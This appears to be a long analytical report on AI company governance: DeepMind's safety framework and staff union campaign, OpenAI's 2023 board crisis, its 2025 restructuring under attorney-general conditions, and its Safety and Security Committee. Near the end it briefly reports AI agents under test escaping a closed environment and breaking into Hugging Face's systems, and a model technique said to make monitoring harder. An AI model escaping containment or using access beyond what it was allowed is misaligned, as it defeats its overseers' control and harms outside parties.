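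Google may consult outside experts "as needed", and it "aims" to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not dealt with. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new version's earlier warning levels and stronger security. It criticises the framework's governance section, a single short paragraph, for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

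This vagueness could have legal consequences, since California's SB 53 binds Google to its framework. A regulator could object if nobody had approved a dangerous model, but would struggle to show that the wrong people had approved it, because the framework doesn't specify who should.

Changes in 2026 moved these decisions further from the laboratory's founders. In August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chairman. According to Axios, Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge and reports to Pichai. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes Hassabis's new role as strategic and reports that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California.

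Google also decided to move its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports fears inside the company that the team would lose some of its independence and ability to spot risks in new models. The move would not necessarily have that effect, since distance from the people who build a model can make it easier to criticise. But it brings the team closer to Google's lobbyists, who have reasons to play down bad news about a product.

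### The staff campaign for an outside body

Some of DeepMind's employees have revived the demand for independent oversight. In a May 2026 letter they gave Google ten working days to recognise two unions or agree to mediated talks, according to Fortune (2026). They asked for an independent ethics body, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* connects the campaign to a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful purpose". It also reports that 98 per cent of votes in a ballot of UK workers were for unionising, though the result did not oblige Google to recognise a union.

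On 12 November the unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which handles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising *WIRED*'s reporting, reports that about 1,000 staff were eligible. A union official complained that management had treated earlier meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 employees.

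If the unions win recognition, Google will have to bargain with them, which is more than the founders' ethics board publicly achieved. But where UK law compels recognition, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to cover more. Google could therefore recognise the unions and still refuse to discuss an ethics body. Staff would then have to rely on the leverage Hassabis once had, the threat that valuable researchers might leave.

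## OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023

Unlike DeepMind, whose founders never got a board that could overrule Google, OpenAI had a nonprofit board that controlled the company, owed no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

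### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars, mainly for computing power, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first investors, and the nonprofit would own anything above the cap.

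The nonprofit's board had to put OpenAI's mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this priority even if it meant losing their whole stake. Fried and Reiter quote a notice advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

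The directors also chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. According to Fan and Nguyen, the board could decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the technology after that point.

After several departures, the board had six members in November 2023. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

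The departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). After the departures, he and the three independent directors held four of the six seats.

### From dismissal to return

Before the vote, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman's conduct. He sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

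At noon on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board had the legal authority to do this, and Microsoft heard about the decision only moments before the public did. But in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples.

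By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were pressing the board to reinstate Altman. They had no vote, but OpenAI depended on their money, and Microsoft provided much of its investment as cloud computing. OpenAI's executives also told the directors that the company would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was a defensible reading of the board's legal duty but was unlikely to reassure employees.

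The directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday the board appointed a chief executive for the second time in three days, replacing Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had championed Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The four directors told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Within hours, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. This made a mass departure much easier, because employees could now leave together and keep working for Altman.

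On Monday more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures out of 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 out of 700. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

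Employees had money at stake too. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. It is hard to say how many signed for this reason. Signing also did not always mean having confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of OpenAI's long-term safety teams, later testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

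The board gave in on Tuesday. It could legally have refused, since neither Microsoft nor the employees could remove a director, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Its legal position still gave it some bargaining power. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

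### What the directors had not heard

Much of the evidence about what the directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look dishonest, but some of their most useful evidence came from Sutskever, who had a financial reason to protect the company. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

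The best-known complaint concerns the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Taylor and Summers have replied that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers didn't think the launch needed the board's attention, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its release.

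A second complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need review by the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She checked with Kwon and concluded that this was untrue. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Sworn evidence therefore supports the claim that Altman misrepresented legal advice about a safety check, but the evidence that the model skipped the check is much weaker.

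The directors also said that Altman tried to turn them against each other. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said in a podcast, reported by Fortune (2024), that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and at one point he supported removing Toner.

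McCauley also testified that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest. During this period, Altman controlled OpenAI's start-up investment fund even though it was legally separate from the company. Fan and Nguyen criticise this arrangement, but also cite reporting that it was meant to be temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty at the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the lawyer then said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

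The nonprofit board had full legal authority to delay ChatGPT or insist on a safety review for any model, but it could use that authority only if someone told it in time that there was a decision to make. McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. The directors relied for much of their information on Altman, the person they were supposed to supervise. The board of Blue Bell Creameries had the same weakness, and its managers didn't tell it about contaminated ice cream.

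The directors' other sources were also narrow, and the board barely tested their evidence before deciding to remove Altman. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He did not check her accounts with the other people involved. The memo suggested several employees whom the board might interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Secrecy probably limited the checking further, because interviewing more employees would have increased the risk that Altman found out.

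### Whether the dismissal was about safety

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as reasons.

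WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the old board had acted in good faith.

These findings deserve some caution. As Fortune (2024) noted, OpenAI published only a summary. The committee belonged to a board that took over as part of the agreement to bring Altman back, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. The summary confirms that the directors gave their real reasons in public, but it leaves open whether Altman misled them, as they had alleged.

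The trial testimony mostly supports the firm's account of the directors' motives. On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She described her criticism as "completely management related". Former directors testified that they removed him over concerns about his honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight.

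Some evidence connects Altman's firing with safety. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that directors feared Altman was commercialising products too quickly, and the board told employees that it was defending the mission. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI towards "any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals. The alleged lie about the deployment safety board also concerned a procedure meant to catch dangerous models.

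The claim that the board fired Altman over safety is therefore too strong. None of this testimony identifies a model that the directors wanted to stop, or a safety measure that they had ordered and Altman had refused. But WilmerHale's wording can also mislead, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't rely on him for information about safety. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk, similarly argued that a board could not accept Altman's conduct if he had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, according to Piedmont Exedra.

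### Whether a board can act on safety

People often conclude from the same events that no board can stand up to investors and employees on safety. Toner and McCauley came close to this view in a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, which argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. Fan and Nguyen think Altman's return showed that business and financial pressure could override safety concerns. They also think his return would make safeguards harder to impose in future.

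The pressure was real, and some of it would return if a board blocked a profitable model. Investors would still want returns, employees would still own equity, and Microsoft would still provide the computing power. A competitor might again offer jobs to anyone who disagreed with the decision.

But the board removed a popular chief executive rather than trying to block a model. Employees had to choose between him and directors whom many of them hardly knew. If the board had ordered a three-month delay to a release for more tests, employees could have disagreed and still kept their jobs, their colleagues and most of the value of their shares. Altman might have obeyed such an order, if only because openly defying it would have given the board a much clearer reason to dismiss him.

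The directors also made avoidable mistakes. They gave key partners no advance notice and employees no convincing explanation. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had investigated properly, lined up a successor who supported its decision and published its evidence might still have lost, but it would have had a better chance. The episode is good evidence that legal authority alone can't hold a company together, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a well-informed board ordered a specific safety measure.

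Such decisions would have been hard even with good information. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. Directors may therefore have to delay a model without proof that it is dangerous, even though the downsides of delay are obvious.

### Guardians with too much power or too little

Fried and Reiter interpret the episode as a failure of guardians who can override investors. They argue that OpenAI's directors did too much, rather than giving in to investors. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stake and set back its own mission. Altman stayed, and most of the directors behind his removal lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors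 would have let this happen.

The argument is strongest about the danger to investors. OpenAI could easily have collapsed that week, and the directors had no financial reason to prevent it. But the investors who stayed did well, since a funding round less than a year later valued the company at $157 billion. The harm to the mission is also hard to establish. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, so he might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had motives unrelated to safety, and say only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

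Fan and Nguyen draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the board was too weak because it had no strong means of checking a dominant chief executive and was not clearly accountable to anyone outside the company. They also criticise the directors themselves, faulting D'Angelo for developing a chatbot platform that competed with OpenAI and questioning whether Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, affected their independence.

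Both readings are partly right. Investors had no legal way to stop the board from destroying their stake, as Fried and Reiter say, but the board also lacked the information and support it needed to supervise Altman week to week. Letting investors remove the directors would have protected their money but would not have given the board more information about safety. Regular reports from safety staff and a required vote on major releases would have given the directors options short of firing Altman.

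In March 2024, the new board created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and gave Altman back his seat as a director. The nonprofit kept control of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

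## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but it dropped the plan the following May. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, with conditions, not to oppose a revised version. Most of what is publicly known about the nonprofit's present powers comes from those conditions.

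### The 2024 plan and the states' power to object

Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), by a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the plan, puts the nonprofit's reported stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent of the company depending on the valuation. OpenAI had not promised that the PBC would adopt the nonprofit's mission. Even if it had, the PBC's directors would only have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit could not have stopped them from releasing a model.

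A business can usually reorganise without a state's permission, but a charity controlled OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise what charities do with their assets. In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans came out, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California law makes that state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mainly responsible for supervising charities that do business or hold assets there, wherever they are incorporated.

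OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who had a reason to take the credit. OpenAI may have had another motive. Not For Private Gain notes a February *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such powers can protect the mission, but they also protect the existing directors from large investors.

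Two of the terms are better evidence of the states' influence, because a takeover defence would not have required them. OpenAI had to bar directors from considering profit in safety decisions, and it had to find nonprofit directors from outside the company's board.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's agreement with the nonprofit, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the restructuring. The two documents contain largely the same conditions. The California memorandum works much like a contract, in that neither side can end it alone and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It gives no rights to employees, users or the public.

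Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. They could intervene if the nonprofit's directors appointed PBC directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the PBC's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, and so can the shareholders by a two-thirds vote. However, the PBC's charter bars other shareholders from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

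The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the common shares at the time of the restructuring. Removing a director against its wishes would require about 90 per cent of all other votes, assuming one vote per share and full turnout. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. It enforces this power mainly by making appointments, and could go to court if anyone else tried to appoint a director.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including selling the company, changing its mission and, with some exceptions, creating new shares that carry a vote for directors. However, the Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and under the memorandum its board makes that decision.

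According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important condition is that the PBC's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which stayed with the Foundation. On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, the PBC's directors can weigh the mission against profit. The agreements don't define exactly which issues count as safety and security, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation.

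The mission-only rule is hard to enforce. OpenAI promised Bonta that the charter would contain the rule, and it does, so one questionable decision might not be enough to show a breach of the memorandum. Shareholders might sue directors for ignoring the charter, but the rule requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation could remove the directors responsible. If it did nothing, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation's own directors had neglected their duty. Anyone who brought such a case would need evidence of what the directors had considered, which the minutes may not record.

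The attorneys general have a right to advance notice of major changes. The Foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But Bonta has no veto, so if he opposed a change, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

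Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI has to work with the office on the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations". A state official can therefore make OpenAI's leaders discuss a risk, though these meetings don't decide anything. If OpenAI refused to meet, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the promise.

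Two further conditions are easier to check. Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the PBC's board. The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission", which Delaware does not normally require of PBCs. Bonta could take OpenAI to court for appointing too few separate directors or failing to publish a report. A vague report would be harder to challenge, because the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain.

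### What the nonprofit lost and kept

Not For Private Gain's comparison shows that the restructuring left the nonprofit with less power than it had before, but more than it would have had under the 2024 plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in which the mission comes before profit | All | None | Safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can require safety measures |
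| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit lost direct authority over management. In 2023 its board could dismiss the chief executive, whereas the Foundation now appoints the directors who make that decision. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation would have to use its safety powers or its choice of directors to prevent a sale.

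The Foundation received a much larger financial stake, worth about $130 billion at the time and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the mission-only rule should keep its financial interest out of safety decisions, but directors will still know what a delay could cost the charity.

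OpenAI also kept its Charter, a statement of principles that says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lévesque (2026) quotes this line in *Public Good or Private Gain?* alongside similar promises by other AI companies. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The agreements require the PBC to publish the Charter and use its principles. But Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

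The attorneys general have narrower authority than before, because they supervise charities and the charity now controls less of the business. In return, they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. They could easily end up supervising OpenAI more than they did under the old structure, when they had broader authority but no schedule for using it.

### Overlapping boards

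When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which suggests that the two organisations were close.

In July 2026 two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second separate director seven weeks before the deadline.

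The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, calls this "the bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a public relations move, because OpenAI was facing strong criticism over a serious safety incident at the time. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI complied on time and chose someone with the kind of expertise Not For Private Gain had asked for.

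The number of Foundation directors who don't serve on the PBC's board matters more than when they arrived. Only two of the 11, Kolter and Christiano, don't. If all 11 voted on whether to remove a PBC director, the two would need four more votes from that director's fellow PBC board members. They can raise a safety question at a Foundation meeting, but they can't win a vote on it by themselves.

Directors who sit on both boards should know more about the company's plans than the nonprofit's board did in 2023, but they have to switch between two sets of duties, sometimes perhaps within the same day. OpenAI must give them annual training on this. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even well-meaning directors could separate the roles consistently, and argues that the Foundation's power over the PBC would mean little if their main loyalty were to the company.

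OpenAI promised that most PBC directors would be independent, and Sam Altman is the only one who works for the company. But according to Not For Private Gain, most directors have links to OpenAI's business or industry that could affect their judgment. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These interests don't necessarily break the promise, because the PBC's board decides for itself which relationships compromise a director's independence.

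### The annual report and the Foundation's supervision

OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October, although the memorandum sets no exact date for the report.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain which decisions OpenAI treats as safety and security matters, what staff and money the SSC has, how directors handle conflicts between their two roles, and what the SSC knew about recent incidents. Without details like these, OpenAI could present useful products and charitable grants as progress while telling the public very little about whether the Foundation supervises the company.

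The coalition suspects this supervision is weak. It found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the SSC had formally requested two model delays. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to reasonable staff and technology from the PBC for free, and if the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. Any shortage of staff would therefore be at least partly the Foundation's choice.

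Taylor testified in 2026 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that the Foundation's leaders overlook its duty to supervise the company. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, so the remark is weak evidence of how its board behaves.

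The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. It cites Gioino (2026), who reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. But the memorandum protects the version of the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on that point. The new wording may reflect the company's priorities, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed its directors' legal duties.

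### California goes to court

Bonta defended the agreement in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying it ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta promised to keep a close eye on OpenAI, and has since scrutinized it over an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

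California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the Foundation and the PBC, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

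The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws apply whether or not a nonprofit controls the company, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case even if the 2024 plan had gone ahead. It is unclear how much he will also rely on the 2025 memorandum. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it works, which would bind management in a way that the agreed meetings and reports cannot.

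The complaint also gives reason to doubt how much those meetings achieve. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had promised his office timely information about a year earlier. The allegation is unproven, and a company may reasonably be more guarded once it faces a formal investigation.

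OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

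Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the nonprofit's mission as a former donor. In *Musk v. Altman*, filed in 2024, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and profited from it, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion.

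A victory for Musk could therefore have undone the structure that the attorneys general had accepted. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm. They also said that his donations had no conditions attached, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and the jury evidently thought he had known about the conduct for longer. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case on this ground because Musk offered a different timeline, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached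 Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". That overstates the verdict, which concerned only the timing of Musk's claims. The court did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, but it is unclear whether he has filed it. Unless an appeal succeeds, the attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce the Foundation's duties.

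### How a share listing could affect the Foundation

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

Selling shares to the public would not in itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the Class N shares and does not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. The PBC would need the Foundation's approval to weaken those shares, and the Foundation would have to notify the attorneys general before agreeing. The greater risk is that the Foundation's directors would consent, since most of them also sit on the board of the PBC, which wants to attract investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the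 Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

Issuing new shares could make it somewhat easier for investors to remove directors. If the new shares reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to 20 per cent, removing a director over its opposition would take about 83 per cent of the other votes, down from 90. That would still be difficult, and investors could not choose the replacement.

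If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably be a controlled company, because the Foundation alone chooses its directors. It would then be exempt from the exchanges' rule on independent directors but still bound by the memorandum's. If Rule 14a-8 survives, outside shareholders of a listed OpenAI could submit advisory proposals about its safety decisions.

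## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in practice

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of OpenAI Foundation directors, can stop the company from releasing a model. Its chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. But there is no public evidence that it knew of the warning signs before OpenAI's most serious publicly known safety failure, in July 2026.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

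OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the departure of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the company's research on controlling future AI systems. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other members were directors Adam D'Angelo, Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, which kept the power to decide. Altman was therefore helping to review safety practices at the company he ran.

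OpenAI made the committee more independent that September. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, stayed. Managers were to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until managers had dealt with its concerns.

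The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general spelled out the committee's powers. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, including tests that take place long before a release.

Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are told about safety and security. If managers keep a problem from the directors, Kolter won't hear about it either unless he knows enough to ask.

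Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, serve only on the Foundation's board. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sit on the PBC's board. If all three are still on the committee, directors with duties to the company outnumber those without.

### What OpenAI has not published

The Foundation's board set the scope of the committee's authority in a written consent, which OpenAI has not published. A contract gives the committee an "approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant contract wording.

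The wording matters because an approval right could require managers to get the committee's consent before releasing a model, or it could let them go ahead unless the committee objects. Busy directors would have much more control under the first arrangement, because a release they never got round to considering could not go ahead.

It is also unclear what counts as "safety and security". Releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon surely does. A military contract is less clear, and Not For Private Gain wants to know whether the committee reviewed the one OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. The coalition also cites a news report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Managers could treat that as an engineering choice, even though it would affect every later safety check. If managers decide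 which questions concern safety, they also decide what reaches the committee.

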